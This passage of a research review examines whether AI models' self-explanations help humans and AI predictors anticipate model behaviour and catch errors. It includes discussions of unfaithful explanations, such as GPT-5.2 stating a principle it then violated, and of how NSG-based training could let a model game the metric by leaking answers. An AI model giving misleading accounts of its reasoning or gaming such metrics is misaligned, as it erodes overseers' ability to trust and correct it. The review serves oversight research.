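The high scores may not reflect much insight into GPT-4. Hong and Roth found that adding facts to a question changed the models' answers about 35% of the time, while questions written by language models changed them about half the time. Someone who always predicted the same answer as before would get roughly 65% right on the first type and 50% on the second. The rates may differ somewhat for the 50 questions that people saw, but they suggest that part of the difference in scores between the two types comes from this shortcut. Balancing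 the altered questions, as Hase and Bansal did, would have removed the shortcut.

On questions with a reversed assumption, people did worse than chance. In one example, GPT-4 had answered that you couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. Its explanation gave several reasons: Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, and using them would damage them and disrupt the game. In the altered question, someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This removes the first reason but not necessarily the others. The explanation doesn't show which reason was decisive, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4 will change its answer.

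The written justifications help show why the gain was so small. Explanations worked best when they contained a criterion people could apply to the new question. One participant read that American programmes give free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and inferred that few students were guaranteed lunch at school. When the altered question was almost the same as the original, people had usually already predicted the same answer, and the explanation only confirmed it. When the alteration changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered, people remained unsure.

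Explanations also led some people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that it would call police work dangerous, but that comparison didn't determine GPT-4's answer. Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations and don't count how often each pattern occurred. If explanations corrected only slightly more predictions than they spoiled, the result would be a small net gain like the one Hong and Roth found.

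Explanations seemed to help the language models that made the same predictions much more. Accuracy rose by an average of 30 to 32 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by 15 to 16 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. Much of this gain came from the judges guessing more often. Unlike people, they could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong answer.

GPT-4.1's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 66% to 81% with explanations. It guessed on 77% of the questions without explanations and 92% with them, and the accuracy of those guesses rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%, about half the reported gain but still more than people gained. However, the model judges' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so a judge's gain is poor evidence of how much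 an explanation helps a person.

The judges' gains also depended on how the questions were altered. On questions with added facts, GPT-4.1 could predict GPT-4's answers at least 80% of the time without the explanations, and seeing them raised its accuracy by less than 2 points. On questions with a changed word of degree, the explanations raised it by more than 20 points. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look almost useless or very good by choosing one type of question.

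For the language-model judges only, Hong and Roth also measured how often a judge repeated the model's earlier answer as its prediction. GPT-4's explanations usually reduced this repetition. It fell most, by 20 to 30 points, when GPT-4's earlier answer had been wrong and a language model had written the new question. The other alterations produced much smaller changes. When GPT-4.1 read Llama-3.3's explanations, repetition of wrong answers rose or fell by at most about 5 points.

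The judge's task is to predict the model's answer, so repeating a wrong answer is a mistake only if the model's answer changes. A model that gets one question wrong may well get a similar one wrong for the same reason. Less repetition therefore doesn't by itself mean better prediction, though the researchers regard repeating a wrong answer as clearly undesirable.

Although the experiment is recent, people had to predict GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much they would learn from a current model's explanations.

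### When the explanation is partly wrong

A self-explanation might fail to help because it is unfaithful or because people can't use it. These causes are hard to tell apart with a real language model, since nobody knows exactly what determined its answer. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating the AI and setting how faithful its explanations were, which they call correctness.

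Researchers showed 200 people graphs of a jagged line and asked them to predict whether the AI would put each graph in class A or class B. A graph belonged to class A if one short stretch of the line contained a peak, and to class B if that stretch contained a valley. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily find the right stretch by eye. A heat map highlighted the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. For one group, the highlighting was centred on the right stretch. For the other three groups, the researchers moved it sideways so that it overlapped with only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch.

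Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI had used.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average prediction accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted significantly worse when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold of correctness below which further errors in the explanation make no difference. But guessing gives 50%, so people who were already at 54.4% could not do much worse.

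With fully correct heat maps, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance. Of the 51 participants in this condition, 28 predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 outputs correctly, so faithfulness alone was not enough for most people. When the heat maps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the model well.

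Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment can't measure a simulatability gain or show whether a misplaced heat map is worse than none. It does show that people's own sense of understanding is unreliable. In the 55% group, whose predictions were barely better than guesses, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

### Predicting a model and knowing its rule

Some people in this experiment could predict the AI's outputs but not state its rule. Among those shown fully correct heat maps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs, but only 12 of them named the right pattern. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. The reverse also happened among people shown 85% correct heat maps, where nine of the 17 who named the right pattern predicted fewer than 16 outputs.

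Someone can learn which shapes go with class A without being able to describe them, just as people can recognise a face they can't put into words. People who named the pattern but predicted badly are harder to explain. Baer and colleagues point out that their coders may have accepted a brief mention of "peaks" from someone who hadn't grasped the rule. People may also have known the rule but struggled to apply it.

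In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave people an approximate version of an AI's rule and asked them to predict its outputs. One version was a list of weights, which people had to multiply by the attributes of a wine or mushroom and add up. The other was a decision tree, a chain of questions such as whether the alcohol content is above 11. In interviews with 24 students, some did rough sums, while others avoided the arithmetic and went by which attributes looked high. One student found it hard to decide when the total was close to the boundary between the two classes. Students who had to recall a tree sometimes misremembered the threshold.

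In the main experiment, which had 340 participants, people did worse when they had to recall the tree than when they could read it. They also found it easier to predict the AI's output than to change an attribute so that the output would flip. The second task, which is counterfactual simulation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's original sense, takes more reasoning because people must work backwards from the desired output to the input rather than follow the rule forwards.

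Prediction and explanation are therefore best treated as two kinds of understanding, and a supervisor who needs both has to test both. If the model in the warfarin example answers no for every pair of drugs, an evaluator who has seen only questions about dangerous combinations can predict all of those answers correctly while wrongly believing that the model bases them on the bleeding risk. She would discover her mistake when the model answered the paracetamol question.

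## Using language models as the predictors

People are slow and expensive predictors. Hong and Roth's students made too few predictions to show whether a gain of two points was real. Language models can make hundreds of thousands of predictions, enough to measure a gain to within about a point. Researchers can also start the model afresh for every question, so practice in the round without explanations doesn't improve its later predictions. Anyone with the same model and prompts can repeat the experiment.

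Whether a model can stand in for people depends on what the researchers want to find out. If they want to know whether explanations help people, the model has to benefit from the same explanations that people do. Hong and Roth's January study gives little reason to assume that it will, because its model judges often disagreed with people's predictions and gained far more from explanations than people did. Their June paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, treats the degree of agreement between models and people as an open question.

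Researchers who only want to know whether an explanation contains information about the model can test whether it helps any predictor predict better, even one that doesn't resemble a person. But they have to check that the predictor improved because it learned something about the model, and not because the explanation gave it general help with the question or corrected one of its own habitual errors. If the predictor doesn't improve, the explanation may still contain information that a better predictor could use.

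### Normalised simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanations remove, because a predictor that already does well has little room to improve.

Let A₀ be the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them. It gets a share 1 − A₀ of the questions wrong without explanations and 1 − A₁ with them. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the fall in mistakes divided by the original mistakes:

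NSG = [(1 − A₀) − (1 − A₁)] / (1 − A₀) = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the predictor makes 21 mistakes per 100 predictions instead of 30, so NSG is 9/30, or 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, because the predictor makes 7 mistakes instead of 10. NSG is 1 if the explanations remove every mistake, and negative if they add mistakes. If accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.64, NSG is −0.20.

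Dividing by a small number magnifies noise. If chance could shift accuracy by 2 points, it could shift NSG by about 7 points when the predictor's initial accuracy is 0.70, but by 20 points when it is 0.90.

A perfect NSG is also often impossible, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the altered questions many times and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always named the model's most common answer. Its NSG would have been 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The real predictors reached 36% and 35%, so randomness accounts for only a minority of the remaining mistakes.

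### Eighteen models and their own explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. For each question, the models chose between two possible answers and explained their choice. In six of the seven datasets, they read a short profile and judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave the company. The seventh contained dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

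To test an explanation, Mayne and colleagues needed a similar question that the model might answer differently. They looked for another record in the same dataset that differed in at most two attributes. Other methods insert random words or have a language model change one attribute at a time, which can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. For the dilemmas, which have no records to search, the researchers generated pairs of scenarios with the same kinds of characters in different numbers. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, 7,000 in all.

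Five predictor models then did the counterfactual task, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations raised average accuracy for all 18 models being predicted. The smallest gain was for Qwen 3 0.6B, from 65.7% to 69.5%, an NSG of 11%. The largest was for Gemma 3 4B, from 70.4% to 81.2%, an NSG of 37%. GPT-5.2's NSG was 35% and Claude Opus 4.5's was 28%. Very small models gave less useful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models' explanations were not consistently more useful.

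The gain varied much more between datasets. Average NSG was 43% for diabetes and 6% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma 3 model made the predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG on the dilemmas was −30%.

It also depended on the predictor. The table gives averages across the 18 models, with NSG calculated from the published accuracies. The last column shows how often the predictor wrongly expected a change in cases where the model kept its original answer, first without the explanation and then with it.

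| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Wrongly expected a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 39% → 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35% → 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 30% → 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21% → 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17% → 12% |

The two strongest predictors gained the least, even after normalisation. This comparison is rough because they made far fewer predictions than the others, but researchers who used only strong predictors would probably have reported smaller gains.

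The last column suggests one way explanations could help without revealing much about the model. When a question has been altered, predictors tend to predict that the answer will change too. An explanation that argues firmly for the original answer may lead them to predict that answer instead, and they will often be right whatever reasons the explanation contains.

### Does it matter who wrote the explanation?

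Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each self-explanation with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If any reasonable argument for the answer helps equally, the swap should make no difference.

| Model family | NSG with self-explanations | NSG with outside explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
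| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, and the differences are statistically reliable. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee's short service, while Claude's focused on the low salary, junior post, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors were right when they read a model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

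But explanations from a different model that saw only the question and the answer produced between 88% and 95% of the gain.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that outsiders lack. A simpler explanation could also account for it. A model that thinks short service matters most will use that opinion both when it decides and when it explains, without examining its own computation. To test this, researchers could ask a fresh copy of the same model to explain the answer as if another system had given it. If the copy's explanations were just as useful, shared opinions would be enough to explain the advantage.

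### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Even when explanations help on average, some mislead predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate was 15% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and between 6% and 9% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models they list.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women. By that principle, GPT-5.2 should still have continued, but it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. A preference for saving women would have predicted both of GPT-5.2's choices, but its explanation gave no sign of one.

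The label "highly misleading" is a little too strong. Predictors who had read the explanations were wrong about a fifth of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, all five would have been wrong together about three times in 10,000, so something they had in common must have led them to the same mistakes. It may not have been the explanation, because the count includes cases all five would have got wrong without it.

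In the income data, highly misleading explanations were no more common when the altered profile had a different race, sex or age, which is some evidence against the idea that models hide their social biases. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when the altered profile differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh facts relevant to the task.

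The models' stated confidence could help an overseer somewhat in deciding which explanations to trust. Explanations added 11.9 points to predictors' accuracy when the model said its confidence was high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. But high confidence was not a sign that the model's answer was right. The models' answers were right 57% of the time when confidence was high, 58% when it was medium and 68% when it was low.

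### Surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations

Most of what people send to chatbots is much messier than a profile with a dozen attributes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) studies models' unexpected behaviour on prompts taken mostly from real conversations. For example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b".

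Claude Opus 4.6 read 30 responses to each prompt and picked out strange ones. It then edited the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the strange behaviour occurred after each edit. The researchers used these measurements to write claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They kept claims as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. Predictors had to tell the true claims from the false ones.

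Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did. The models' explanations did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of reports from such investigations, each listing the likely causes and the edits that supported them. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues say that the models confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. Weak predictors were less accurate to begin with, so wrong explanations did them little harm, but strong predictors could already predict well from the conversation and sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because of the explanation.

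A separate test supports this account. The models judged who was at fault in personal disputes, and the user sometimes added an opinion. When asked to explain its verdict, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as a reason in 84% of the cases where the opinion had swayed it and in 82% of those where it had made no difference. It had learned to give this kind of explanation without learning when it was true. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, citing the opinion in 61% of the first and 31% of the second.

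Other information about a model can mislead predictors. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and none of them improved predictions. Claude Opus 4.8's AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.814 to between 0.808 and 0.812, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with a tool that describes this activity in ordinary language. How much that tool harmed predictions depended on the predictor, and a test with only one predictor would have missed this.

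### Why the results conflict

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the two studies used different tasks. Explaining a classification based on a structured profile may be easier than explaining odd behaviour in an open-ended conversation.

This is plausible for two reasons. A model that explains a verdict about a patient can mention most of the listed attributes in a paragraph, so it will probably cover whichever one the researchers change, but an explanation of a response to a long conversation can't anticipate every possible edit. Karvonen and colleagues also selected surprising behaviour, including many mistakes. Gemma might not have made the mistake if it had detected that the parameter names were misleading it, so we should expect models to be especially bad at explaining such cases.

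The predictors in the two experiments also started with different information. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, predictors without an explanation saw only the model's verdict on the first question. In the other experiment, they saw the whole conversation, including the model's full response, which may already have contained much of what an explanation from the model could contain.

The quality of the models that wrote the explanations is a less likely cause. Both experiments included Qwen 3 8B, whose explanations had an NSG of 29% on the structured questions. It could reason before answering only in that experiment, but Mayne and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, and those models' explanations still had NSGs of 32% and 34%. The strength of the predictors can't be the whole cause, because the untrained models' explanations didn't help even the weak predictors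 in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment.

Neither experiment tested how well models explain ordinary behaviour in ordinary conversations. Running Karvonen and colleagues' procedure on typical responses would show how much of the difference comes from selecting strange ones.

The experiments' results on self-knowledge also seem to conflict. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. But these models had nearly 24,000 training examples, while the outside models in Mayne and colleagues' experiment had no training on the model they explained. Both results make sense if a model starts out with the opinions that shape its answers and an outsider can learn those opinions from enough examples.

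### Predictors that don't need the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* how a predictor can score well without using the explanation. They examined ConSim, a 2025 procedure for testing explanations of text classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as occupations or emotions. In ConSim, a predictor model sees some texts with the classifier's decisions, and sometimes explanations of those decisions, then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts.

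As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier got half of the new texts wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true class would score 50%. But a predictor that saw only the task description and class names scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if it matched all of the classifier's correct decisions, it must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. It had seen none of the classifier's decisions, so it probably made the same mistakes because the same texts were hard for both systems to classify.

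Explanations then made little difference. Three of the four predictors did slightly better with them, while Llama 3.1 8B did worse. Explanation quality hardly seemed to matter either. One method associated dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against someone being a dentist. When the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, predictors averaged 71% with either explanation.

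On film reviews, predictors gave the true class almost every time, so they were solving the task instead of simulating the classifier. Explicitly telling them to simulate it generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and Poché and colleagues don't claim that predictors ignored the explanations entirely. They tested only predictors with up to 15 billion parameters, without reasoning.

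ConSim's own remedy was to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that predictors had to learn from the examples and explanations what each label meant. But Poché and colleagues found that an explanation could then help predictors without containing anything about how the classifier decided. They wrote one that simply named the class, so that a predictor could learn that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", and it beat every other concept-based explanation in the test.

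These two problems distort the results in opposite directions. When predictors can solve the task themselves, even a good explanation adds little and may look useless, while an explanation that reveals hidden labels may look excellent even if it is otherwise useless.

Poché and colleagues recommend choosing more cases where the model is wrong, using tasks that predictors can't easily solve, and reporting results from several predictors separately. They also want researchers to include an explanation that only leaks the labels, as a benchmark. If the explanation being tested doesn't score higher than this benchmark, a high score is no evidence that it describes how the model decides.

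The structured profiles seem less open to the first problem, because the models got only about 58% of their answers right on the tasks with known answers. A predictor that always answered correctly would often have failed to predict the models' answers. But predictors could still have shared the models' mistaken opinions about, say, which patients have heart disease. Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy that predictors reach without an explanation, so shared opinions can't create a gain by themselves.

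### Model reasoning and highlighted evidence

The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares models' own written explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the answer. An outside method found those parts by changing the input and measuring how the answer changed, so the attributions were decision explanations by a third party.

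Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the model's first answer. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

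| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence, with its most influential words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification the model wrote after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
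| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Quoting a sentence helped predictors much more than fluently rewriting the influential evidence, so the benefit didn't come from readability. Single words gave predictors too little context.

Much of the benefit of the models' reasoning came from information about the passage. For example, one follow-up question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. In its reasoning, the model noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, which any careful reader could also have pointed out. After reading this, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

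The researchers measured this by using one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3's answers, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain carried over to models that hadn't written the reasoning.

Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users after their reasoning helped predictors more than the reasoning itself. The explanations averaged 135 words, compared with 722 for the reasoning, and focused on the attributes that mattered. On the Wikipedia questions, however, reasoning could help a predictor understand the passage. A finding about which form of explanation works best may therefore apply only to the kind of task that was tested.

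### From better prediction to faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Even if this is true, an explanation that helps with prediction may not be faithful. To conclude that it is, we would also have to know that predictors improved because of what they read about the model's reasons, and that the stated reasons determined the model's answer.

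The improvement is well established for questions about structured profiles, but not for strange behaviour in conversations. Its source is much less certain. On the profiles, explanations from other models produced about nine-tenths of the gain, perhaps by making the predictor more consistent or by pointing out relevant facts. Some of that shared gain could reflect the answering model's real reasons, since two models that give the same answer may have the same reasons for it. But only the remaining two to four points of NSG are specific to the answering model.

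Leaked answers are the clearest example of why the source matters. Suppose the model in the warfarin example explains its "no" to ibuprofen by adding, "I would also say no to aspirin and naproxen, and yes to paracetamol." If this is accurate, a reader can predict those three answers correctly, and NSG on them will be 1. Yet the explanation gives no reason for any of the answers, so the reader can't tell whether the model is tracking the risk of bleeding or repeating a memorised list.

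A leak like this could become more likely if developers use NSG as a training incentive, as Mayne and colleagues suggest they could. A model could earn a high score by including answers to likely follow-up questions in its explanations. It could also learn to make its later answers fit whatever explanation it had given. An overseer might welcome that, but it would change the model's behaviour without changing how honest it is about earlier decisions.

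Even if an explanation gives reasons and predictors use them, those reasons may not be the ones that determined the model's decision. A model might conclude from an employee's junior job that they will leave, but explain this conclusion by their low salary. Junior jobs and low salaries usually go together, so both reasons will often lead to the same predictions. An executive on a low salary would help to distinguish the two reasons, but the dataset contains no such person, and Mayne and colleagues exclude invented cases like this as unrealistic. Using existing records makes the test more relevant to how the model will behave in practice, but less able to identify what determined its answer.

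Even if explanations are informative in general, a particular one may not be. GPT-5.2's average NSG was 35%, but its explanation of the car dilemma was a poor guide to what it did next. The models also had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about heart disease or employees' plans. Mayne and colleagues say it is unknown whether explanations would be as informative from a model that was trying to hide its reasoning.

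A faithful explanation doesn't necessarily improve prediction, either. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues' earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The predictor must then work out how the model will answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may well describe exactly how the model compared the first two weights, but the predictor can't tell what the model will answer without knowing what weight it uses for a dollar bill.

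## Predicting where a model will be wrong

The prediction tests described so far measure how well someone can predict a model's answers, but an overseer needs to know which of those answers are wrong.

An evaluator can predict a model's answers without being able to tell which ones are wrong. Suppose a model gives nurses good advice about medicines except when a patient switches from morphine to oxycodone, a stronger painkiller. The right rule in this example is to divide the morphine dose by 1.5, but the model multiplies by 1.5. For a patient on 30 mg of morphine, it recommends 45 mg of oxycodone when the right dose is 20 mg. An evaluator who knows nothing about painkillers could spot the pattern after a few examples and predict every later conversion exactly, but she would also approve them all.

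An evaluator who doesn't know the right dosing rule wouldn't learn it from a faithful self-explanation such as "I multiplied the dose by 1.5." The explanation could make her much better at predicting the model's answers (a large simulatability gain) without giving her any reason to object to them.

A person can also know where a model tends to be wrong without being able to predict its answers. For example, a ward manager who has read a year of incident reports may know that a model's painkiller conversions are unreliable, but not know what dose it will recommend or what the right dose is.

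An evaluator who predicts a model well will therefore not necessarily oversee it well. The two abilities could still often go together in practice if people who understand how a model works also tend to notice when its method doesn't suit a particular case.

### A transparent model that was harder to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Participants saw either the model's formula or only its estimates, and their model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Both models made the same estimate for almost every apartment, so the groups differed mainly in what they could see of the model's workings.

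In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would estimate, saw its estimate and then gave their own. The simpler formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw this formula predicted the model's estimates better than anyone else, but they didn't use those estimates better. On ordinary apartments, their own prices differed from the model's about as much as the prices of people whose eight-fact model was hidden. On average, everyone would have done better by following the model.

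The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and was invented so that the formula would overprice it. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. They probably knew that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom apartment, because a comparison group with no model gave the apartment a lower price.

| Experiment | People | Change from the first experiment | Did people who saw the formula correct the overpriced apartment less? |
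|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they met the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's estimate, and half got a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning, no difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, since a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms removed the difference.

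Anchoring may also have contributed. In the first two experiments, each person's guess at the model's estimate stayed on the screen while they gave their own price. People who knew the formula correctly guessed that the model's estimate would be high. People who didn't know it assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed too low. This mistake may have helped them correct the model by anchoring them on a more sensible price. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the difference persisted in the fourth experiment, in which nobody had to guess.

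In a pilot for the third experiment, participants priced each apartment before seeing the model's estimate for it. Those who had learned the two-fact formula from earlier apartments still gave prices closer to the model's estimates, seemingly because they had absorbed its way of pricing. An evaluator who studies a model until she can predict it may likewise pick up its approach, which would make her first answers a less independent check. The researchers solved this problem by collecting all twelve initial prices before introducing the model.

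In these experiments, the model was a formula with at most eight terms, and members of the public priced about a dozen apartments each. The experiments are old and involved no language models, but they were large. People got better at predicting the model without getting better at catching its mistakes, even on a subject they knew something about.

### Prediction as a stand-in for decisions

Researchers who test explanations often use prediction as a proxy for the decisions they care about. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether this proxy gives the same results as the real task. They analysed data from 183 people who predicted a simulated AI's decisions and 102 others who made the decisions themselves.

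Both groups looked at photographs of 24 meals. For each meal, the AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right about 75% of the time. In the prediction task, people learned the true fat content, saw an explanation and predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, most people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation before giving their own answer. Each explanation either showed four plates that the AI classed as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

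| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's decision correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share who trusted this version more, prediction task | 58% | 42% |
| Share who trusted this version more, real task | 35% | 65% |

In the prediction task alone, the explanations seemed to work equally well. In real decisions, people caught far more of the AI's errors when they saw photographs of similar plates than when they saw ingredient lists. For example, if the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries, four photographs of fries made the mistake visible. People who made real decisions still trusted the ingredient lists more, so a designer who relied on their trust ratings would have chosen the worse version.

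Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people can't do the prediction task without studying the explanation, while people making a real decision can ignore it. They also asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, much as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them examine the explanations more closely.

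The prediction task also told people the true fat content. That is a reasonable way to test whether they understand the AI, but it removes the usual hardest part of oversight, working out the right answer. The evaluator in the morphine example would do much better if someone told her the right dose each time.

### When the evaluator knows the subject

One defense of prediction is that a real overseer would often know the subject. For example, a pharmacist who learns that the model multiplies the morphine dose by 1.5 would see at once that its conversions are dangerous.

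Being able to predict a model's answers is most useful for the ones the evaluator won't read. If a pharmacist can see that the model recommends 45 mg, she can compare that with her own figure of 20 mg without predicting anything. But once she understands the rule the model follows, she can tell the hospital to stop using the model for dose conversions like this one and to recheck all the past ones. A colleague who only judges answers one at a time would have to catch each mistake separately.

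Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their model's formula to predict one of its errors. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed an apartment to expose the fault. They say this would have been harder with a hidden formula. Their participants had the same formula but were busy pricing apartments, while the researchers were looking for a case where it would fail. Transparency may therefore help auditors who search for a model's weaknesses more than it helps people who review its answers all day.

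Knowing the subject also matters after someone has spotted a likely error. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people used an AI's help to guess from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Seeing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped people trust it more in the cases where it was more reliable, but this alone wasn't enough to make their decisions more accurate.

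Zhang and colleagues think the benefit may depend on whether people know something that makes up for the AI's errors. Their participants were about as accurate as the AI and had much the same information. Suppose that on records where the AI's confidence is low, it and a person are each right only 60% of the time. She wouldn't be more accurate on average if she overruled the AI, even if she correctly saw that it was unreliable on those records. She could pass them to someone who knows more, but the experiment didn't include that option.

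### Guessing failures from a few examples

Most people who use a language model have no formula that shows how it decides, so they infer what else it can do from the answers they see. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this inference the human generalization function. It gives the probability a person assigns to a model answering one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

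They argue that a better model can do worse in use if people misjudge what it is good at. Suppose one model can answer only arithmetic questions. Its users realise this and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. Its users reasonably assume it can do the easier kind too, so they give it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, it will be right two-thirds of the time.

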